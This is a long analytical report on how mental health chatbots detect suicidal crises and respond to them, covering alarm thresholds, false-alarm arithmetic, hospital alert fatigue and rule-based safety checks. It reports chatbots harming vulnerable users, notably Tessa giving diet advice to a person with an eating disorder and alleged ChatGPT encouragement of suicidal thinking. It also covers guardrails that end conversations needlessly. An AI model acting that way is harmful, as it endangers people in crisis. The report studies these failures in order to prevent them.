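If nobody ever calls the hotline number on the screen, e is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100%, so no level of risk justifies the interruption. If the response makes a real crisis worse, as cutting someone off might, C_M is negative and the system should never use that response.

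The harm from a missed crisis and the harm from a false alarm both depend on the response, so one trigger may need several thresholds. The harm values in this table are invented, and one unit is the harm from one unneeded crisis banner.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Harm averted in a real crisis | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis banner | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Phone call from a clinician | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
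| Police visit | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20% |

If all three responses shared a threshold of 0.1%, police would visit people with a one-in-1,000 chance of being in crisis. With a shared threshold of 20%, a person with a one-in-six chance wouldn't even see a banner.

### Where the cost ratio comes from

Cerebral, an online mental health company, used this formula for its crisis-message detector. Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would review to avoid missing one real crisis. After discussion, they settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 4.8%. Swaminathan argued in Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) that the choice of cutoff "should not be made by the people building the model" and belongs to the clinical teams who use it.

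Cerebral had some excuse for not surveying patients, because a specialist read every flagged message before anyone contacted the patient. A false alarm therefore mostly took up staff time. When software contacts users directly, users bear much of the burden of false alarms and should have a say in the ratio of false alarms to missed crises.

A miss at Cerebral was also less serious than it sounds, because support staff still handled the messages the detector passed over, and company policy required them to send any crisis to the specialists. A miss therefore usually meant a delay. Before the detector, a response took more than nine hours on average, while with it, a specialist typically looked at a crisis message within 8 to 13 minutes. If no human reads a chatbot's conversations, a miss may never be discovered, so its designers can't simply adopt Cerebral's ratio of 20.

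The formula also assumes that the trigger's scores are calibrated, so that about 5% of messages scored at 5% are real crises. Cerebral's classifier was trained on messages of which 32% were crises, but in ordinary use the share was 0.55%. A classifier trained this way tends to overstate the risk. The team therefore searched its data for the cutoff with the lowest weighted total of missed crises and false alarms, and reports using 0.01 rather than 0.048.

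Even the reported cutoff of 0.01 is doubtful. The paper gives a median score of 0.019 for harmless messages in the month of live testing, which would put more than half of them above the cutoff, but the reported specificity of 97% means that only about 3% were. Applying the formula to a language model's stated confidence raises a similar problem, since the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues reported high confidence in their answers for every emergency they missed.

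### Reducing the miss rate to zero

If a language model answers only "crisis" or "no crisis", its designers can't set a numerical threshold, but they can change its instructions. Samantha Weber and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) tested the effect of doing this on 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot. Five clinical experts independently labelled each segment. The researchers then gave one language model, without additional training, five sets of instructions, each telling it to flag risk more readily than the last.

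Measured against the clinicians' consensus, the model's miss rate fell from 87% with the least sensitive instructions to 0% with the most sensitive, while false alarms rose. With instructions slightly less sensitive than the most extreme, it missed 1.1%. Knowing which model a trigger uses is therefore almost useless for predicting its miss rate. The model took less than a second on average, fast enough to check every message during a chat.

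A miss rate of zero is not impressive by itself, because a program that flags every message also achieves it. The sample was also small. Even if all 200 segments had been crises and the program had caught every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The model mostly erred on segments the clinicians disagreed about. Weber and colleagues conclude that these errors mainly reflect uncertainty in the cases, which a better model would not remove. They propose accepting more false alarms but making each one less harmful. A flag would put the chatbot into an "emergency mode", in which it keeps talking supportively under stricter safety rules. This lowers C_F in the formula, which justifies a lower threshold.

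### A million conversations

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85% in simulated conversations. Suppose a trigger with those rates screens a million conversations, 1% of which involve a person in crisis.

Of the 10,000 conversations with a person in crisis, the trigger flags 9,200 and misses 800. Of the other 990,000, it wrongly flags 15%, or 148,500. That makes 157,700 flags, of which 9,200 are real crises. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are real, is about 6%. In general,

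PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In the simulated test, by contrast, 92% of the flags were right, because about two-thirds of the conversations were unsafe.

A higher specificity means far fewer false alarms. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a specificity of 99.4% for Sona, a mental health chatbot. The next table applies this specificity and the earlier one to a million conversations, keeping sensitivity at 92%. It also repeats the calculation with a base rate of 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users.

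| Base rate | Specificity | Missed crises | Correct flags | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 800 | 9,200 | 148,500 | 5.8% |
| 1% | 99.4% | 800 | 9,200 | 5,940 | 60.8% |
| 0.15% | 85% | 120 | 1,380 | 149,775 | 0.9% |
| 0.15% | 99.4% | 120 | 1,380 | 5,991 | 18.7% |

As crises become rarer, the number of false alarms barely changes, but their share of all flags grows. At a base rate of 0.15%, the less specific trigger raises more than 100 false alarms for every real crisis it finds. The rate per conversation could be lower still, because OpenAI's figure is a percentage of people, and someone who mentions suicide once in a week may have a dozen other conversations that week about unrelated things.

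The 99.4% figure probably overstates how well the trigger would perform in ordinary use. It comes from 309 "strict-negative" dialogues, in which clinicians had found neither a current crisis nor an ambiguous warning sign. The trigger wrongly flagged two of them. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from 97.7% to 99.8%, so the 990,000 harmless conversations could produce between about 2,000 and 23,000 false alarms.

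Real users also write harmless messages that sound dangerous, such as a joke about wanting to die or an account of a crisis long past. Suppose 5% of the harmless conversations are like this, and the trigger wrongly flags 30% of them and 0.6% of the rest. False alarms then rise from 5,940 to about 20,500, and the PPV falls from 61% to 31%. Cerebral's classifier also did far worse on a test with many such messages.

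Checking each message separately also creates more chances for error. If a trigger with a specificity of 99.4% per message checks 40 harmless messages in one conversation, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.994⁴⁰, or 21%. Errors on neighbouring messages are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower. Developers should therefore say whether a specificity refers to messages, conversations or people. Nobody outside the companies can confidently fill in the table for consumer chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes research on real-time detection within deployed products as virtually nonexistent.

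### When to show the banner to everyone

Whether a PPV of 6% is good enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times worse than an unneeded banner, the 800 misses in the first row of the table add up to 800,000 units of harm and the false alarms to 148,500, for a total of 948,500. Showing the banner in every conversation would cause 990,000 units, so detection reduces the total harm by only about 4%.

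The gain is small because the base rate of 1% is already above the threshold of 0.1%, so without the trigger, the rule would be to show the banner in every conversation. The trigger is useful only if the risk in the conversations it doesn't flag is below 0.1%. It is just below, since 800 of those 842,300 conversations are crises, or 0.095%.

With a ratio of 20, the same trigger causes 164,500 units of harm, compared with 200,000 for doing nothing and 990,000 for showing the banner to everyone. The ratio can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in the classifier. A developer who thinks the ratio is 1,000 should seriously consider a crisis link that is always visible, with the trigger reserved for stronger responses. This calculation assumes that users would still notice a link they see every day.

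### What a missed crisis costs

Deaths after conversations with chatbots show how much is at stake, but they don't show how many deaths a safety response would have prevented. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counted 11 suicides connected with chatbot use between March 2023 and December 2025, and stressed that they were "linked to, not caused by" the chatbots. Such a count omits deaths that never reached the news and can't include people who are alive because a chatbot helped them.

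Months after Sophie Rottenberg died, her best friend found a log of nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave it to NPR. The log records what Rottenberg told a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry and what the chatbot replied. Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but the log can't show what Rottenberg would have done without the chatbot. Her parents decided not to sue, so no court has examined the question.

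Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

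These cases are weak evidence for a lower threshold. ChatGPT evidently detected some danger in Rottenberg's messages, since it gave her the crisis line. If the Raine family's figures are right, 23 messages would have exceeded almost any threshold a designer might choose. In both cases, more flags would have helped only if they led to a different response.

For the same reason, C_M remains uncertain. To estimate it, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar people in crisis with and without the response. Until they do, designers can calculate the threshold for several values of e. If they think a banner averts between 0.1% and 1% of the harm, C_M varies tenfold, and the threshold varies by roughly the same factor.

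### What a false alarm costs

An unneeded banner is a small annoyance to a user who is joking. Ending the conversation is more serious, particularly if the person is distressed but not suicidal. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites work by Collins and colleagues in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

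An unwanted police visit is harsher still, because it can frighten the person and expose a private conversation to relatives or neighbours. It can be hard to tell whether such a visit was a false alarm. In the Sona study, police visited one participant who had told a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The participant denied any suicidal intent to the officers, who could not know whether the danger had passed or the person was hiding it.

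People may also stop mentioning suicide if they hear that the chatbot calls the police. Suppose the trigger catches 92% of 10,000 people in crisis and misses 800. If 5% of the 10,000 stop mentioning suicide, the trigger can't detect those 500 people, and they aren't counted in its miss rate. If it still catches 92% of the other 9,500, the developer will report the same sensitivity, but 1,260 people in crisis will get no response instead of 800. It is hard to measure how many people react this way because there is no record of what they chose not to say.

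False alarms can also make other people in crisis wait longer. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, the 157,700 flags in the example would take about 13,100 hours, or a year's work for roughly seven full-time reviewers, and 94% of that time would go to false alarms. Crisis services have had little capacity to spare. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts in 2020. A chatbot that sends thousands of extra people to such a service may delay help for those who contacted it directly.

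As with the defibrillators in the MADIT-RIT trial, a trigger that fires more readily is not necessarily safer.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have years of experience with software that raises too many alarms. In 2018 Epic, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors want to catch sepsis early because prompt treatment is associated with lower mortality. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

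An independent test by Andrew Wong and colleagues, published in 2021, found much lower accuracy than earlier reports had. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and that only 12% of its positive results were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

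Nurses had reported too many alerts before those results appeared. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan then paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into its first wave of COVID-19. The model may have been less accurate for patients with the new disease because it was trained on data from other patients. But the study notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when there are too few staff to answer them. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in that first wave died or needed intensive care, so many alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients.

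Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four US health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new version performed better than the original in all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

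The model still produced many false alarms. The researchers set the cutoff at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before the patients met the formal criteria. At that cutoff, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

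The right cutoff also differed between sites. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's cutoff. Chatbot developers should expect similar differences between services such as a homework helper for teenagers and a companion app for lonely adults, and should set each threshold using data from the service where it will run.

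Fatigue undermines the decision rule's assumption that each alarm has no effect on the next. Suppose a hypothetical sensitive trigger catches 92% of crises but raises so many false alarms that reviewers properly check only 60% of its flags. They then act on 55% of crises. If a less sensitive trigger catches 80% and reviewers properly check 90% of its flags, they act on 72%. Lowering a threshold can therefore leave more people without help even though the trigger misses fewer crises. The remedy is to measure sensitivity as the share of crises that reviewers act on, and to include their workload when choosing the threshold.

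Sepsis is also much more common than suicidal crises are among chatbot users. It affected 2.2% to 7.1% of the hospital visits in the four health systems, about 15 to 47 times OpenAI's 0.15%.

### Why NICE advises against predicting suicide

Psychiatrists have long tried to sort patients by their risk of suicide. In 2022, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines for England, advised against it. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, clinicians should not use risk tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They should focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

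The advice is firmer than the evidence NICE gathered for it. *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included two British studies, covering about 11,000 hospital presentations for self-harm, though NICE acknowledged that neither met the review's criteria. One compared assessments by emergency staff with those by mental health staff, and the other compared nurses with psychiatrists. Neither tested whether patients do better with a risk assessment than without one. The committee therefore relied mostly on its members' experience. It also decided not to call for research on machine learning because it thought new results were unlikely to change practice.

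In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel criticise NICE for drawing strong conclusions from a review that excluded nearly all the available evidence. Their objection to the process is fair, but studies outside the review give little support to the older scales. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* cites a study from 2017 or 2018 in which most scales predicted repeated self-harm no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse.

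Machine learning algorithms still miss many crises and raise many false alarms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* combined 53 studies published up to April 2025. The algorithms had a sensitivity of 45 to 82% and a specificity of 91 to 95%, but in the groups studied only 6 to 17% of the people they flagged went on to self-harm or die by suicide.

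The analysis also estimated what would happen in other populations, using the positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much a flag raises the odds:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds after a flag = odds before × LR+

With a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best the algorithms achieved, a flag raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. That matches the analysis's positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1% for populations where suicide and self-harm are rare. Where the initial risk is about 2%, the PPV is 17%. The trigger with 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity has a ratio of about 6, no better than these algorithms. If its specificity were 99.4% with the same sensitivity, the ratio would be about 153.

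A tool with a low PPV can still be right about the great majority of patients, though, if it calls almost everyone low-risk, because few patients die by suicide. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) told British training bodies that risk tools have a PPV below 5% and are therefore "wrong over 95% of the time", which is true only of the people a tool flags.

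NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, which briefs doctors on newer NHS England guidance, reports that 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide had been judged low-risk at their last contact. This can happen even when the risk labels are somewhat informative. Suppose clinicians label 1,000 patients high-risk and 9,000 low-risk, and 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk patients die by suicide. The high-risk patients were more than twice as likely to die, but 80% of the deaths were in the low-risk group.

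NHS England's guidance adds that suicidal impulses fluctuate, and that people may have no planned intent minutes before they act. This favours a chatbot trigger, which can check what a person writes in the moment, whereas a clinic may assess them once and not see them again for months. Detecting a crisis that someone is describing now is also a different task from forecasting a death within the next year. NICE's advice therefore doesn't rule out a trigger that offers extra help, but it is a reason not to use the same trigger to withhold help, for example by hiding the crisis line from people with low scores or refusing a request to speak to a human because the software detects no danger.

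## Fixing the response in rules once the alarm is raised

If a language model chooses what the person sees after a trigger fires, the crisis line may appear in one conversation and be missing from the next, as happened with ChatGPT Health's banner. Designers can limit the model's role to different degrees. Some chatbots use only sentences that people wrote in advance. Others use a model to generate replies until the trigger fires, then show a fixed message. In the least restrictive designs, the model still writes the crisis reply, but software specifies what to include or checks the result.

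### Chatbots that follow a script

The early mental health chatbots sent only prewritten messages. Woebot, which appeared in 2017, followed a decision tree, asking a question and choosing its next line based on the answer. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* describes its first trial, in which it told users that it was closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person. Wysa, another popular chatbot, also began with scripts.

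Tessa was a scripted chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers built it with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, and it led users through eight prewritten conversations on subjects such as body image and exercise. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report that they read up to 52,129 comments from the 2,409 people who used Tessa and found that fixed wording did not make its answers safe.

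Tessa's writers had scripted praise to follow almost any reply. When Tessa asked what made users feel good about themselves, one said they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa responded, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, proposed not eating, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The team later replaced much of the praise with neutral sentences. With that change, Tessa would have thanked the second user for thinking about the question, without praising the plan not to eat but still without addressing it.

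Tessa also had a crisis module triggered by certain phrases, which activated nine times during the study. One user wrote about "only hurting myself" by joining in negative talk about bodies, and Tessa asked whether they had thought of taking their life. The user said no, but the exchange looped for another ten lines. The user then wrote "I broke the bot" and never came back. The team switched off Tessa's less important keyword triggers but kept the crisis trigger because it might catch a real crisis.

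When a chatbot follows a script, reviewers can find a bad line and correct it for everyone. Chan and colleagues spent at most 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts. After many corrections, they found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 comments. Scripted chatbots are still in use, and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) reports high satisfaction among users of one.

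### How Tessa began giving diet advice

A scripted response is certain only until somebody changes the software. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used a generative model to compose new replies. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA had decided to close its helpline and was promoting Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and advised her to cut calories. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots of the conversation.

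Cass and NEDA disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said it was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, who ran NEDA, said nobody had told the charity and that it would have refused. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, said the chatbot was designed so that "it couldn't go off the rails", but she was describing the version her team had tested, and by then the public was using a different one.

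The generative feature may not explain every fault. In October 2022 another specialist had complained that Tessa was steering her towards "healthy" snacks. Rauws said this line was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an AI algorithm sorted users' answers by their tone. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But the commentary's main example is the "great qualities" reply, which Chan and colleagues list as a fault in a standard scripted answer. They used the tone detector to repair it.

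A safety response should be locked once clinicians approve it. A few lines of code can compare each outgoing message with the approved list and block any that isn't on it. Had such a check been kept separate from Cass's upgrade, it would have blocked the replies Maxwell received.

### What a script misses

Scripted chatbots have become less popular because they often misunderstand people, and a person in crisis who has just been misunderstood may not try again. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a scripted Woebot with a partly generative one in a two-week trial of 160 adults in late 2023. Each version summarised the user's problem and asked whether it had understood. Users confirmed the summary 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% with the scripted one.

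The generative version operated within fixed rules. A classifier screened everything users typed, and if it flagged a message as a sign of intended harm, the system offered the user a list of helplines instead of sending the message to the language model. The team later reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. But when one user said only that they were "hungover", a reply that passed the review said this can mean having had a good time. No rule prohibited that reply because nobody had anticipated it.

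However, the trial is weak evidence about crises. It excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Everyone on the research team also worked for Woebot Health.

Woebot Health closed its app in 2025. According to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026), Wysa now combines "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework". Most designers therefore have to restrict a model, which could otherwise write anything, when a wrong sentence would do the most harm.

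### One fixed message

The simplest restriction is to stop the model and show text written by people. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* (2026) describes this approach in CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong. When a term on its trigger list appears, such as "suicidal", "death" or "giving up", the software suspends the model and displays a static emergency screen with 24-hour hotlines. A version of Woebot for adolescents, described in *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, also searches for listed phrases, then reminds the user that the app isn't a crisis service and offers helplines.

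Clinicians can approve every word of such a screen before anyone sees it, and engineers can test that it always appears when triggered. The only uncertainty left is whether it is triggered for the right patients. A patient who writes about a parent's death may get the same emergency screen as a patient who has a suicide plan for tonight.

Designs also differ in how they affect the conversation. Ash's crisis banner leaves the chatbot's reply unchanged. At the other extreme, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbot Clare R also blocks further use of the app, though it is uncertain whether this helps people. Several studies in the same review gave no detailed crisis protocol.

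### The highest score wins

A system with more than one trigger also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Anian, which is meant for people who are pregnant or have recently had a baby, uses the higher of its text and voice ratings, as *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* describes:

combined risk = max(text risk, voice risk)

The risk levels are high, moderate, low, none and unknown. If the combined risk is moderate or high, the software blocks the model's reply and its spoken version, and instead shows fixed safety content with a prompt to seek human support.

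| Text risk | Voice risk | Combined risk | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | High | Fixed safety content |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Fixed safety content |
| None | Unknown | None | The model's ordinary reply |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The model's ordinary reply |

The last two rows show a weakness. "Unknown" ranks lowest, so if the voice service breaks down, a user whose danger was audible only in their voice gets an ordinary reply. Engineers call this failing open. A fail-closed design takes the more cautious action when the facts are uncertain. Anian's developers could not just move "unknown" to the top, though, because a typed message has no voice rating and the software would then block every typed conversation. They would have to distinguish a rating that doesn't apply from one that failed to arrive.

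Taking the maximum also increases false alarms. If each of two ratings wrongly reaches "moderate" for 5% of harmless messages and the errors are unrelated, the combined rating does so for almost 10%. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes wound-treatment software that has a similar tradeoff. A word such as "necrotizing" puts a case in the top risk tier regardless of the rest of the text.

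Anian's rules for rating text made no errors in a test of 233 samples. The developers had defined the scenarios in advance, and they caution that the rules could still miss people in real use. They have not yet measured how much the block on generated replies contributes, and independent experts have not yet reviewed the fixed messages.

### Telling the model how to respond

The loosest design lets the model write the response but changes its instructions once the alarm is raised. In the version Areias and colleagues built, a small classifier reads each new message with the whole conversation so far and readily flags possible risk. A larger language model then checks every flag and rejects those that come from a metaphor, an academic question or a past event with no sign of current risk. If it confirms the risk, the software adds a protocol to the chatbot's prompt.

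For self-harm, the protocol tells the model to acknowledge what the person disclosed, state the safety concern openly, point to a resource such as 988 if the danger is imminent, and then continue the conversation. If the signal is ambiguous, the model should ask a clarifying question first.

The checking step is worth having. On a set of single messages from the chip company NVIDIA, it cut the share of harmless messages flagged from 10.0% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. On posts from Reddit, the share of harmless posts flagged fell less, from 7.5% to 5.9%.

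To test the whole system, the researchers turned Reddit posts into 200 fictional patients. A language model played these patients in conversations with two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Whenever the system first confirmed a risk, the conversation split into two branches, and the chatbot received the protocol in only one of them. Five psychologists rated the responses without knowing that they were comparing two conditions. The table shows the estimated share of each rating.

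| Rating of the response | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with protocol | Qwen alone | Qwen with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No response to the risk | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the gain came from responses that would otherwise have been too weak. The two chatbots started far apart and finished almost level, which suggests that a good protocol can make up for a model's weaker safety training. The size of the gain is uncertain for GPT-5-chat, with a 95% interval of 7 to 50 percentage points, compared with 39 to 74 for Qwen. About one response in eight still failed to escalate properly, so an inserted protocol cannot replace a circuit-breaker rule that supplies the crisis number.

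The conversations were all synthetic. All but one of the researchers worked for Sword Health, which developed the system, and the other had received a fee from the company. The psychologists agreed only moderately about which responses were appropriate. They also rated responses only where they had seen a risk, so the study can't show how the protocol affects a harmless conversation after a false alarm.

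The protocol can help only after the system has detected the danger. Per conversation, the system had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85. Per message, specificity was 0.96 but sensitivity was only 0.57, so the system missed 43% of the messages that at least one psychologist had marked as risky. Sensitivity is much higher per conversation because a long conversation gives the system several chances to detect the danger.

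Timing accounts for part of the gap. Of the 264 conversations with a risk, the system first flagged it at the same message as the psychologists in 146, earlier in 5, and later in 92. It never flagged the risk in the other 21. In the late cases, the chatbot answered the first disclosure without the protocol, and in 55 of them the flag came two or more messages late. Some of this lateness reflects reasonable disagreement, because the psychologists also differed from one another by more than one message in a quarter of the conversations that at least two of them had flagged. The standard was also strict, since a risk counted even if only one psychologist marked it. When the researchers counted only risks that a majority marked, sensitivity per conversation rose to 0.98 and specificity fell to 0.70.

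### A rule base that clinicians wrote

Software can also check the model's reply before the user sees it. In Lyu and colleagues' system, this inspection consists of four checks, with rules settled by two trainee clinical psychologists. Each check covers a single user message and the reply to it.

| Check | It fires when | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crisis resource | Severity is "crisis" or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Replaces the reply with a fallback message |
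| 2. Referral | Severity is moderate or above, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Keeps the reply and adds a referral line |
| 3. Medication | The reply names a drug and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Replaces the reply |
| 4. Reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or approves of the behaviour | Replaces the reply |

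If several checks fire, those that replace the reply take precedence over the one that adds a line. If more than one replacement check fires, the first in the table applies.

Severity follows its own rule. It is "crisis" if the message contains any of four warning signs: thoughts of harm or steps towards it, acute distress about the person's own life, a mention of lethal means, or a question about medication quantities. Without a warning sign,

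severity = max(distress, impairment)

where a language model grades distress and impairment in daily life as none, mild, moderate or high.

Suppose a user writes that nothing works any more and that they can't go on with their life like this. The chatbot replies that it is sorry, urges them to call a crisis line tonight and suggests telling a therapist how bad things have become. The system first collects its sixteen facts, seven about the message and nine about the reply. The next table gives plausible answers for this invented case. If the language model can't determine a fact, the software uses the more cautious value.

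| Fact | Answer | Value the rules use |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of harm or steps towards it | Can't tell | Yes |
| Acute distress about own life | Yes | Yes |
| Lethal means mentioned | No | No |
| Question about medication quantities | No | No |
| Level of distress | High | High |
| Level of impairment | Can't tell | High |
| Context | Neither self-harm nor disordered eating | The same |
| Any crisis resource in the reply | Yes | Yes |
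| 988 or 911 in the reply (text search) | No | No |
| Referral to a professional | Yes | Yes |
| Drug named; dose; instructions; numeric target; approval of the behaviour (five facts) | No to all | No to all |
| User's emotion validated | Yes | Recorded, but no check uses it |

The acute distress alone makes the severity "crisis". Check 1 therefore requires 988 or 911, and "a crisis line" doesn't count, so the check fires. Check 2 doesn't fire because the reply mentions a therapist, and nothing in the reply triggers checks 3 or 4. The software replaces the whole reply with the fallback message. The reply would have passed unchanged if the chatbot had written "call 988 tonight". The software would still have blocked it if the chatbot had given a British helpline number instead, because the clinicians limited the list to US numbers.

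If the language model had answered "no" to the first two questions, severity would have dropped from "crisis" to "high" and check 1 would not have fired. The reply would have gone out without a number, even though the software had applied every rule correctly.

### What the proof covers

Lyu and colleagues checked the rules with Z3, a program that proves logical statements. To prove a property, Z3 searches for a combination of facts that would violate it. If it can show that none exists, the property holds in every case.

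The seven properties concern severity and the first check:

- Severity is "crisis" exactly when there is a warning sign.
- It is never lower than the grade for distress or for impairment.
- Without a warning sign, it equals the higher of the two grades.
- Two raised grades don't add up to something worse than either.
- Without a warning sign, it never exceeds "high".
- A reply without 988 or 911 sets off check 1 if there is a crisis or a self-harm context, and no other reply does.
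- Disordered eating alone never sets off check 1.

The researchers also ran the rules on every valid combination of facts. Eleven facts have yes or no answers, which gives 2,048 combinations. Two have four grades each, which gives 16. The two facts about crisis resources have three valid combinations, because a reply can't contain 988 without containing a resource. The total implies four possible contexts:

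2,048 × 16 × 3 × 4 = 393,216

In every case, the rules produced exactly one outcome, and a reply passed only when no check had fired. The run also showed that each check can fire and each outcome can occur.

Most of the seven properties restate how the clinicians defined severity, so proving them reveals little about whether a patient is safe. They become useful when someone edits the rules. During the project, one clinician decided that self-injury without suicidal intent should also require a crisis number, but that disordered eating should not. The team added the condition, and proving the last property in the list confirms that the exception works. After any later change, Z3 can repeat the proofs within seconds and catch a mistake that a person might miss. Tessa's designers had no such test when they found that fixing one bug could create another.

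The proof doesn't cover the fifteen facts that come from a language model. For example, Sewell Setzer's last question was whether he could come home right now. A model that read only that question could answer "no" to all four warning signs. The cautious defaults would not help, because they replace only missing answers and would leave a confident wrong answer in place. Lyu and colleagues have no clinician labels for most of the individual facts, so they can't say how often the model gets them wrong.

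### The price of caution

The cautious defaults can make the software replace replies unnecessarily. Lyu and colleagues tested them on replies to 500 borderline health prompts, which sound risky but which at least four of seven safety filters had judged harmless. After the team revised the rules and the questions to the model, the software replaced 80 replies (16.0%), up from 30 (6.0%).

The new rules caused only 6 of the 50 extra blocks, and the rest came from the new wording of the questions. One edit narrowed the definition of acute distress to make it more precise, but it led the model to give 56 answers in the wrong format. Repair software recovered these as "can't tell", which the system treated as "yes" by default, so all 56 users would have received a crisis message.

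The software left only 56 other replies unchanged. It added a referral line to the remaining 364, in 359 of them because the model could not grade the user's distress or impairment. If the software had treated "can't tell" as "no", it would have replaced 24 replies and left 471 unchanged. If it had sent every uncertain case to a human, someone would have had to review 431 of the 500.

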